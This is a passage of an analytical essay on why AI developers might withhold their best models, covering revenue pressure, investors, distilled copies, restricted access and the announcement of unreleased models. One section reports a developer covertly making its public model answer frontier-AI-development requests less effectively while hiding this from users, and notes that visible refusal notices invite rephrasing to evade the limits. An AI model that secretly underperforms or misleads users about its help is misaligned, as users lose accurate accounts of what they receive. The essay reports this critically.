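Anthropic's results for the second quarter of 2026 are better evidence. In April, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which Fortune (2026) called an unusual stance for a company valued at around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to go public. Revenue that quarter was about two and a half times the previous quarter's, and Anthropic made an operating profit. By May its estimated valuation was $965 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Withholding its best model for a few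 months evidently didn't deter customers or investors. But Anthropic was still selling other recent models, and it had more demand than it could serve.

Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release a model. Its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote, and an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. But shareholders can sell their shares, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise $100 billion by selling new investors a stake of about 6 percent. If its value fell to $150 billion, it would have to sell them 40 percent.

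Investors react to sales. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. Revenue growth had slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to about 45 percent in the third. A general sell-off in technology shares probably contributed to the cut.

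On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" for safety. He said the company would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But some employees of frontier developers who had direct knowledge of what releasing the unreleased models could mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had postponed a training run for more than a month.

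Anthropic's business was growing very quickly during that delay, as it was during the delay for Mythos Preview. The company has not yet had to choose between its promise and a serious loss of revenue. Zvi reads its prospectus as saying that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. In September, Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to pace frontier development.

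### How quickly a model must pay for itself

A new model has only a short time to earn back its cost. Sevilla and colleagues examined the finances of GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They couldn't isolate the model's revenue, so they counted all of OpenAI's revenue for those four months.

| GPT-5's four months as flagship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
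| Inference, for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the models | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

After paying for inference, OpenAI had a gross profit of about $2 billion, roughly 30 percent of revenue. Its other running costs used up nearly all of that, and it also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement. Even the gross profit covered only 40 percent of the preceding research, which cost $5 billion. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to earn back the cost of the research, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

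Sevilla and colleagues compare models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly. A developer that withholds a model for three months may miss the whole period in which the model is better than anything else on sale, and then have to sell it at the price of an ordinary one. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-5, it would still have earned some of the $6 billion from its older models, but it would have had less to offer once Gemini 3 Pro came out.

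Which research to count is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Sevilla and colleagues counted only research from the four months after OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, although earlier work also went into GPT-5 and some of the $5 billion will help later models. They also note that a model that loses money can still be a good investment, because it shows customers and investors that the company is making progress, and the next model may earn far more.

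Margins have since improved, at least at Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 81 percent of its revenue after the cost of serving paying and free users, if Tom's Hardware's estimate for free access is right. At that margin, GPT-5's $6 billion in revenue would have left $4.9 billion, almost enough to cover the cost of the research in four months. Higher margins make a quick payback possible, but they also increase the profit a developer gives up for each month it delays release.

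### Losing customers to rivals

How much revenue a developer loses by withholding a model depends on what its rivals are selling. Competition appears to have hurt Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when its growth slowed. Zvi thinks it struggled against OpenAI because users disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions problems with data retention in Anthropic's Fable models, and claims that AI use dips in the summer. Anthropic was releasing models throughout, so the slowdown suggests that a developer's growth can suffer simply because its models are less attractive than a rival's. Withholding a better model would have the same effect.

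Open-weight models limit how long a developer can hold back its best models, even if its closest competitors do the same. They trail closed models by only about four months, according to Epoch AI figures that Yeni Şafak cites. If that lag holds, a frontier developer that releases nothing for four months will be selling models no better than ones anyone can download. On the developer platform Vercel, open models, which are cheaper, handled more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent on the platform, so they were evidently willing to pay much more for some tasks.

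A developer that sells only older models risks losing the premium that customers pay for the best ones. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September. Morningstar, an investment research firm, found that the price of processing text with AI had fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024. A developer can keep its prices up by offering something that rivals can't match, but rivals can usually match last year's model.

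Existing customers matter even more when they account for most of the growth. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, which means that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who left. If a rival had the better model, much of this additional spending could go to the rival without anyone cancelling a contract.

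Some restrictions cost money even when the developer doesn't want to withhold a model from ordinary customers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Stricter checks on who may use a model would eliminate some of this income and would probably turn away a few legitimate customers too.

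If a developer holds back its best model alone, its rivals can take its customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. It loses less if they hold back too. This helps to explain why Anthropic calls for developers to slow down together but won't commit to slowing down alone.

### Companies with other sources of income

Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, so it has no other major source of revenue if customers leave. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising, and Google also has a large cloud business. Either company could use its best model on its own advertising systems and make money from it without giving outsiders access. If they withheld a model, they would lose some customers but could still pay for the next one.

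If Google's customers switched to Claude, Google would recover part of its loss as one of Anthropic's suppliers, resellers and largest shareholders. Its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

A parent company can afford to lose sales for longer than a standalone developer, but not indefinitely. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion in late 2026 in its largest ever sale of shares, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers. Investors were growing uneasy about whether this spending would pay off. Meta's shareholders might be more patient than Anthropic's because Meta has other profits, but they might also ask why those profits should pay for a model that nobody can buy.

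OpenAI falls in between. It depends on AI for its income, but it has close to a billion users, many of whom use ChatGPT out of habit rather than comparing models for each task. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising could add between $2 billion and $15 billion a year even if the number of users stopped growing. That revenue depends on people continuing to use ChatGPT, which they may do if its model is good enough. OpenAI could therefore probably withhold its best model for longer than Anthropic before its consumer revenue suffered, although its business customers would leave sooner than consumers.

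### Would investors pay for a secret effort?

Investors don't need to see sales if they have another reason to believe a company will win. If they expected automated research to produce an overwhelming lead, they might prefer the company to use every chip for that research. Giving up a sale would then no longer put off investors, so the multiplier in the financing loop would fall toward one, and the customers' share in the example would drop from 43 percent back toward 20 percent.

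Investors have waited a long time for profits before. Sevilla and colleagues point to Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. But Uber was selling rides throughout, and investors could watch the number of customers grow. Its example therefore doesn't show that investors will keep funding a loss-making company when they can't see anyone using its product.

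A developer could show selected investors its internal test results or let their experts try the model. That would work for a few large backers if they could tell a real research lead from an impressive demonstration. It would be much harder with public shareholders, because a company can't explain its plans to them without also informing its rivals.

Investors would also have to believe that they would receive their share of the gains. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to weigh the public good against profit, and its founders can outvote everyone else. A government might also take control of a system powerful enough to give one company a decisive lead. The larger the expected lead, the less ordinary shareholders can count on existing property rights still holding.

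Suppliers have a simpler reason to invest, which is that developers buy their products. Nvidia gets paid for its chips whether Anthropic uses them to serve customers or to do research. A chipmaker might therefore keep financing a developer that had stopped selling its models, as long as it believed the developer could eventually pay. Amazon and Google have less reason to do so because they also earn money by reselling Claude.

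### An explosion too short to need new money

If automated research advanced fast enough, a developer might not need new investors. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and share sales in November raised that to about $237 billion. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, so the money would cover more than three years at that rate without any revenue. If its costs quadrupled every year, roughly as its compute spending did between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the money would last about 14 months. In *AI 2027*, only eight months pass between OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 and the arrival of Agent-4.

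Anthropic could therefore afford to stop selling throughout the explosion in that scenario. However, it would need to already have most of the chips, or at least firm contracts for them, because suppliers take far longer than eight months to build new data centres. It would also have to stop selling at the right time. If it stopped a year too early, it could run out of money before the explosion began, and by then its customers would have moved to a competitor.

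Few companies could take that gamble. Anthropic has this much money because people bought the models it released, and those sales persuaded investors to finance a much larger expansion. This cycle may therefore favour release for years, until a developer has saved enough to be able to stop. A developer could also reduce the risk by selling its older models while keeping its best one for research.

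## What can a developer sell while keeping its best model?

Older models lose value quickly, so a developer that keeps its best model for research needs something newer to sell. Its options differ in how much they earn, how much they give away to rivals and how many chips they take from research.

| What the developer sells | What it earns | What rivals can still learn | Compute for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
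| A cheaper model distilled from the best one | Most of the usual revenue, if the copy beats what rivals sell | Much of what the best model can do | Little per answer |
| The best model with some uses blocked | Nearly all the usual revenue | Anything outside the blocked uses | As much as a general release |
| A limited volume of the best model | High revenue per chip, but fewer sales | Enough for distillation, unless the limits are very tight | As much as the developer allows |
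| The best model, to chosen customers | Whatever a short list of customers will pay | Little, unless a rival is on the list | Usually little |
| Products built on the best model | Subscriptions and usage fees, but no API sales | More, the more kinds of request the product accepts | As much per answer as API access |
| Discoveries made with the best model | Uncertain, and often years away | The discovery, and that such a model exists | None, though the research itself needs chips |

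### A cheaper copy

A developer can distil its best model into a smaller one and sell only the smaller model. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought this would let developers profit from a model without giving up their competitive advantage.

Anthropic may have done something similar in 2024, when it trained Claude 3.5 Opus, the top model in its range, but didn't release it. Bloomberg reported that Opus improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost warranted. The chip analyst Dylan Patel and his firm SemiAnalysis thought Opus performed well, but claimed that Anthropic preferred to use it to generate training data and score answers for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* quotes both accounts, and in both, the cost of running Opus was the obstacle to releasing it. Sonnet became much better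 but cost about as much to run as before, so Anthropic had little reason to sell Opus as well.

Generating the training data for a copy is cheap. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes 4 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's output. OpenAI could produce that many tokens for less.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol shows how close a cheap model can come to an expensive one. OpenAI launched it shortly after shelving the more capable GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI claims that Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Sol equals GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and comes within 2.1 percentage points of it on a test of computer use. Astra still leads on a test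 of scientific work, where it costs $23.80 per task and Sol costs $5.47. Sol also fails a safety test of computer use in 4.3 percent of cases, compared with 2.4 percent for Astra.

OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Astra, as the prices in Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* show, so Sol is not a substitute for a withheld model. But if OpenAI had kept Astra internal and sold only Sol, customers and rivals would have lost equally little in coding, the part of AI research in which models have helped most. A developer that sells a model so close to its best one keeps only a small part of the research lead it would have gained by selling nothing.

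Tests like these may overstate how much of the original model's ability a copy has. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. AI research includes many long tasks, so a copy that matches the original on a coding test could still be much worse at research.

How many chips a cheaper copy frees also depends on how much more customers use it. Suppose the copy needs a fifth of the chips per task. The developer gets back 80 percent of the chips that served those customers if they request the same number of tasks, but none if the lower price leads them to request five times as many.

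### One model with different safeguards

A developer can also sell its best model but block the uses it wants to keep to itself. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026, when it launched one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions. It charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* notes that this was twice the price of Opus 4.8,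 although Fable 5 led it by only four points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic evidently expected customers to pay a lot for a small improvement. If they do, a developer that sells only its second-best model gives up a lot of money.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, and at first it hid this from users. According to the model's system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the limits applied to work such as building pretraining pipelines, training infrastructure and AI chips. Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made it less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing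 models.

Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the limits visible. Fable 5 now refuses requests that fall under them or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user. This probably makes the limits easier to evade, since a rival who sees the notice knows to rephrase the request.

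Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, thought the measure had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. Anthropic's stated reason could still be sincere, because a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a safety reason to stay ahead of them. Either way, Anthropic is selling its best model while withholding one of the model's most valuable uses.

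Blocking this use costs little. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. If revenue is proportional to traffic, that is $300,000 for every $1 billion of sales. But the figure is low partly because the limits are narrow. AI researchers also clean data, fix ordinary code and analyse results, and rivals could still use Fable 5 for all of this. Wider limits would protect more of Anthropic's lead but would also affect more customers. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that even these limits would hinder people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

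### Fewer answers or fewer customers

Limiting how much customers can use a model saves chips. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it let customers who paid by usage buy as much as they wanted, but planned to include the model in flat-rate subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay for it separately until Anthropic had enough capacity. Heavy users on a flat rate take chips from research without paying more, so they are the obvious customers to limit first.

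Volume limits do less to stop distillation. Anthropic's largest customers each spend at least $10 million a year. At Fable 5's price, $10 million buys 200 billion tokens of output, 50 times as many as it takes to distil R1. A limit low enough to rule out distillation would therefore cost Anthropic most of its business with these customers. A looser limit could still prevent a rival from running thousands of automated researchers on the model.

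A developer can instead choose its customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to add more cybersecurity organisations in consultation with the US government, and to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. Restricting access cost Anthropic little, because everyone else could buy Fable 5. When it restricted Mythos Preview in April, it had no public version to sell. Choosing customers protects a research lead only if the developer chooses carefully. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, run much of the world's computing infrastructure but also develop AI models.

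### Products instead of access

In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (Big Technology, July 2026), the journalist Alex Kantrowitz makes the case for selling products instead of the model. He argues that competition will push down the price of access to models, because Chinese developers give away strong open-weight models, and Google, Meta and SpaceX can afford to build AI without making much profit on it. He expects as many as seven developers to share the frontier, and most of the profit to go to companies that have the best products or own the chips that run AI.

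What a developer should sell then depends on its lead. If one or two developers are far ahead of the rest, they should sell access at a high markup, but if several are about equally advanced, they should sell products built on their models. Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, with a narrow lead. A developer in that position may be better off keeping its best model to itself and using it to build products that competitors can't build with older models. Established software companies are vulnerable because of their ageing products and rigid organisations, but they could defend themselves if they could rent the same model.

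Both developers already sell such products. Anthropic has Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI has built its coding agent Codex into a larger ChatGPT app.

Kantrowitz himself raises two objections. First, developers would probably lose their API revenue just as they were preparing to sell shares to the public. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, though some of that may be for products such as Claude Code. Second, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just rejected the idea in an interview, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and calling the concentration of power with AI "terrifying".

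Altman's statement is consistent with OpenAI's *Our principles*, which sets the goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". But people who can use ChatGPT arguably have AI in their hands even if they can't build their own software on it. Two of OpenAI's later decisions are better evidence because they conflict with Kantrowitz's strategy. OpenAI began selling Astra through its API in September, and in December it agreed to supply the model to Grok Build, which competes with Codex.

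The argument about narrow leads also has a problem. If a rival's model is nearly as good, a software company that loses access to the best one can rent the rival's instead. The developer's products are then clearly better for only a few months, and it has to win customers who will stay after that. The price of access also hasn't fallen as far as Kantrowitz's argument requires, at least at Anthropic, where margins were still high in the first half of 2026.

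Products vary in how much they protect a research lead. Claude Code accepts almost any programming task, so selling it gives rivals much of what they would get from the API, while a design tool gives them less. OpenAI's own staff once used Claude Code. Neither kind of product saves many chips, because the model still has to do the work, although the developer can send easy requests to a less compute-intensive model without asking the customer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that the company wouldn't have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He also said OpenAI needed to see how people used its models in order to improve them. Products can provide that feedback, an advantage over purely internal use.

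A developer that sells only products also has to guess what customers need. When the payments company Stripe tested Fable 5 on a codebase of 50 million lines, the model finished in a day an update that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe knew which change it wanted and could tell whether the result worked, but Anthropic could hardly have designed a product for that job in advance. A general coding agent lets customers find such uses themselves, but rivals can find them too.

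### Selling discoveries

A developer that sells discoveries can keep the model to itself. A drug company that buys a promising molecule learns very little about the AI that designed it, and the developer doesn't need chips to run the model for customers.

Anthropic has done some of the work this would require. Its protein specialists used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Working with design tools but without human help, the model produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets, which Anthropic is now investigating. These are the company's own results, and the candidates still need years of laboratory and clinical tests, which most drug candidates fail. In genomics, Mythos 5 built a small model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*. Anthropic plans to publish that work, which may help its reputation but won't directly bring in sales.

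One researcher pointed out to Field and colleagues that specialists can often make better use of a model than an AI company can. But the developer doesn't necessarily earn more by selling them access. Suppose a drug company could create $100 of value with the model and would pay $30 for access. If the developer could make $40 of profit by doing the work itself, it would prefer to do that. It should sell access if the drug company would pay $50, or if the cost of laboratories and failed drug candidates cut the developer's profit to $20.

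Discoveries are unlikely to replace Anthropic's revenue soon. The company has to pay for chips every month, but a drug earns nothing until late in its development. Software and trading strategies can make money much sooner, but a developer that sold them would be competing with some of its best customers.

### When partial sale is enough

Customers can't buy the model a developer keeps to itself, so they compare what it sells with what its rivals sell. Suppose a developer's internal model scores 170 on a capability index and the best rival model on the market scores 160. The developer can sell a weaker model that scores 162 and keep its customers, while its internal model stays 8 points ahead of anything on the market. If the rival model scores 168, the developer has to sell something close to its best model, so it gains very little by withholding the best one.

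A developer can make up for a slightly weaker model by charging less. A customer with millions of routine requests may choose a model that costs a fifth as much over one that scores slightly higher. Customers are less likely to do this when mistakes are expensive, as in a large software project, and Anthropic's high prices suggest that many customers have work of this kind.

The developer also has to keep improving what it sells. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, a rival would close a 2-point gap in about seven weeks. The developer could sell a better copy each time a rival caught up and still keep its best model internal, but only if its research advanced at least as fast as its rivals'. If it advanced more slowly, each new copy would have to be closer to its best model.

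## Why announce a model that is not for sale?

A developer can also benefit from its best model without selling it, by showing what the model can do. OpenAI has done this several times since late 2024, and in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician did it with an unreleased version of Claude. How much a developer gains depends on who hears about the model and whether they have good reason to believe what the developer claims about it.

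### Investors, customers and rivals

Investors want evidence that research spending produces something. Sales are the best evidence, but a striking result from an unreleased model can partly replace them and usually comes sooner. The developer also doesn't have to use any chips to serve customers.

Customers may put off switching to a rival if they expect something better soon. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled this in a 1986 paper on product preannouncements. Customers in the model arrive one after another, and each gets more out of a technology if many others use it, as with an operating system. Without an announcement, early customers adopt the old technology and its growing user base attracts later ones, so a better technology can fail because it came too late. If its maker announces it in advance, some early customers wait for it, and their adoption attracts later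 customers. Farrell and Saloner showed that the announcement can leave customers as a whole worse off, because people who already own the old technology lose the benefit of a growing network.

Network effects are weaker for AI models, since one firm's use of Claude does little for another's. Customers wait mainly because of the cost of switching. Suppose a customer's current model is worth $80 a month to it, a rival's is worth $100, and each change of supplier costs $50 in testing and rewritten software. The current supplier now announces a model worth $130 a month. The customer could move to the rival and come back later, gaining $20 a month in the meantime but spending $100 on the two switches. Waiting is therefore better if the new model arrives within five months. If each switch costs only $5, waiting is better only if the model arrives within about two weeks. A developer therefore gains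 little from this tactic if its customers can leave easily, and even less if it never sells the model.

Rivals may give up a race they think they have lost, or they may try harder. In September 2026, OpenAI seems to have tried harder merely because it expected others to get a result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a personal capacity, were close to a result on equations that describe how fluids flow. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI took up the related Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that rival researchers were near a solution. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that OpenAI spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel. OpenAI announced its result on the day the two men posted theirs. The company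 strongly denies accusations that it used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools.

### When to believe an announcement

Software buyers call a product "vaporware" if it arrives long after its announcement, or never. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao found evidence consistent with some software firms deliberately announcing products too early, to keep competitors out of a market. Such announcements can work for a while. David Dranove and Neil Gandal found in 2003 that the announcement of DIVX, a DVD competitor that failed in 1999, had temporarily slowed DVD adoption.

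Evidence is convincing if faking it would cost more than the developer would gain from being believed. An announcement that raises the value of a $2 trillion company by 1 percent is worth $20 billion to its shareholders. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million on Navier–Stokes, which is less than a thousandth of that, so the expense of a demonstration is very little proof.

Evidence is more useful if outsiders can check it themselves. They can then detect a fake no matter how much the developer spent on it, and a company caught faking evidence may lose its reputation and face shareholder lawsuits. Five announcements show how much outsiders' opportunity to check can vary.

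| Date | What the developer or its staff showed | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Test scores of OpenAI's o3 | A different version, in April 2025 |
| 19 July 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model's solutions to olympiad problems | Not part of GPT-5, launched in August 2025 |
| 6 October 2026 | 722 mathematics manuscripts from an OpenAI model | Still unreleased in late November |
| 20 November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude | Research version still unreleased in late November |
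| 22 November 2026 | OpenAI's pretraining progress since GPT-3.5 | Most recent model in the data still internal |

### Test scores and olympiad medals

When OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, it invited safety researchers to apply for early access. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, tested the preview on unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI also reported a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems on which earlier models had scored under 2 percent. Outsiders had more reason to doubt that figure, because OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of its problems.

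The version of o3 that went on sale four months later scored lower. ARC Prize measured 53 percent at a medium setting, and OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. Epoch AI measured about 10 percent on FrontierMath, though on an updated set of problems and perhaps with less compute. The December scores may have been accurate, but customers who waited for that model did not get it. The preview did not discourage rivals either. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google all released new reasoning models before o3 went on sale.

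In July 2025, OpenAI's experimental model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded the proofs for the company. OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them, but outsiders had to take its word for the conditions under which the model had worked. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the olympiad's own graders had marked its solutions. Within two weeks, it gave subscribers a faster but weaker version of its model. OpenAI said it would release nothing with comparable mathematical ability for several months, which was too vague for customers to plan around.

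### Hundreds of manuscripts

The unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result also produced the 722 manuscripts that the company published in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People have to check the others, which OpenAI warned could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

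Hundreds of original results would be hard to fake, but by publishing them all at once, the company left much of the checking to other people. The number of successes is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Assuming each manuscript solves one problem, a model that attempted 1,000 problems succeeded 72 percent of the time, while one that attempted 100,000 succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Either record would impress mathematicians, but the second would be much weaker evidence that the model could reliably do a given piece of research.

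### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced a proof with a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. He built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

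Computer-checked code can still mislead, for example if it proves an easier statement than the famous one. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which the proof passed within about a day:

- Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
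- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checking programs accepted the proof.

The last check matters because any one program may have bugs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

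On 25 November, researchers at Anthropic published a compact version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day, and the software found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the original proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation of the ideas still has gaps. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

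Outsiders could therefore check the proof more thoroughly than almost any other claim about an unreleased model, but they learned much less about the model itself. Alpöge's note didn't identify the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, though Mills describes it as an unreleased "research" version. The Lean code doesn't show how much of the work Claude did or how much compute it used. In August, Anthropic said it didn't expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof, so the success probably surprised people inside the company too.

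The timing invited suspicion because Alpöge published the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He had found it the previous Sunday and messaged Amodei about whether he could announce it, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He called the timing "horrible", said there had been "a constraint to respect" and denied the cynical reading. If Anthropic had wanted the proof to raise its offering price, it would have publicised the result before setting that price on 18 November. Good news afterwards could still benefit existing shareholders and help the company raise money later.

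### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI disclosed how quickly its pretraining had improved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A model in pretraining assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability it gives to the correct token at position *i*. A lower score means better predictions. On code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was about 37 percent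 for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the later model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's score to 0.76 at the earlier pace, but would need about one at the later pace. They excluded the newest model, which was still internal, from their trend estimate.

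Outsiders can analyse the published scores but can't repeat the measurements, because the test data come from OpenAI's own codebase. Zvi's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden acceleration is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Zvi doubts that Ord is right, but notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure.

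Pachocki published the scores to argue for common limits on development. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross certain levels of perplexity and other measures until they had better ways to monitor what their models do. He acknowledged that the scores show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

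OpenAI's willingness to give up a secret is some evidence that it wants shared limits. It is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, since false scores would have misled rivals instead of helping them. OpenAI may also have wanted to stay in the news and become the reference point for other developers, as Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests.

The proposal will mean little unless outsiders can compare developers' scores. Microsoft's AI chief objected that the scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki concedes the difficulty but thinks developers could solve it if they agreed to be transparent. He didn't say what milestone would let developers pass the first limit, or who would verify that they had reached it, as Reuters noted in a report cited by International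 Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A limit on perplexity alone would also leave developers free to improve their models' reasoning through reinforcement learning.

### Attracting researchers

A developer that wants its best model to attract recruits has to tell people about it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives hiring as one of three reasons why AI companies don't already work in secret. The essay suggests that a well-known product gives its makers status that a good salary elsewhere can't match. People who want to change jobs are also more likely to remember to look at a famous company's vacancies.

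Announcing a model that is not for sale can help a developer recruit, because researchers who know the model is much better than anything on sale have to join the company to use it. Secrecy can still put researchers off. Apple began letting its AI researchers publish their work in late 2016, after years in which people in the field had said its secrecy made recruitment harder. But those researchers wanted to publish papers, and a developer can allow that without selling its best model.

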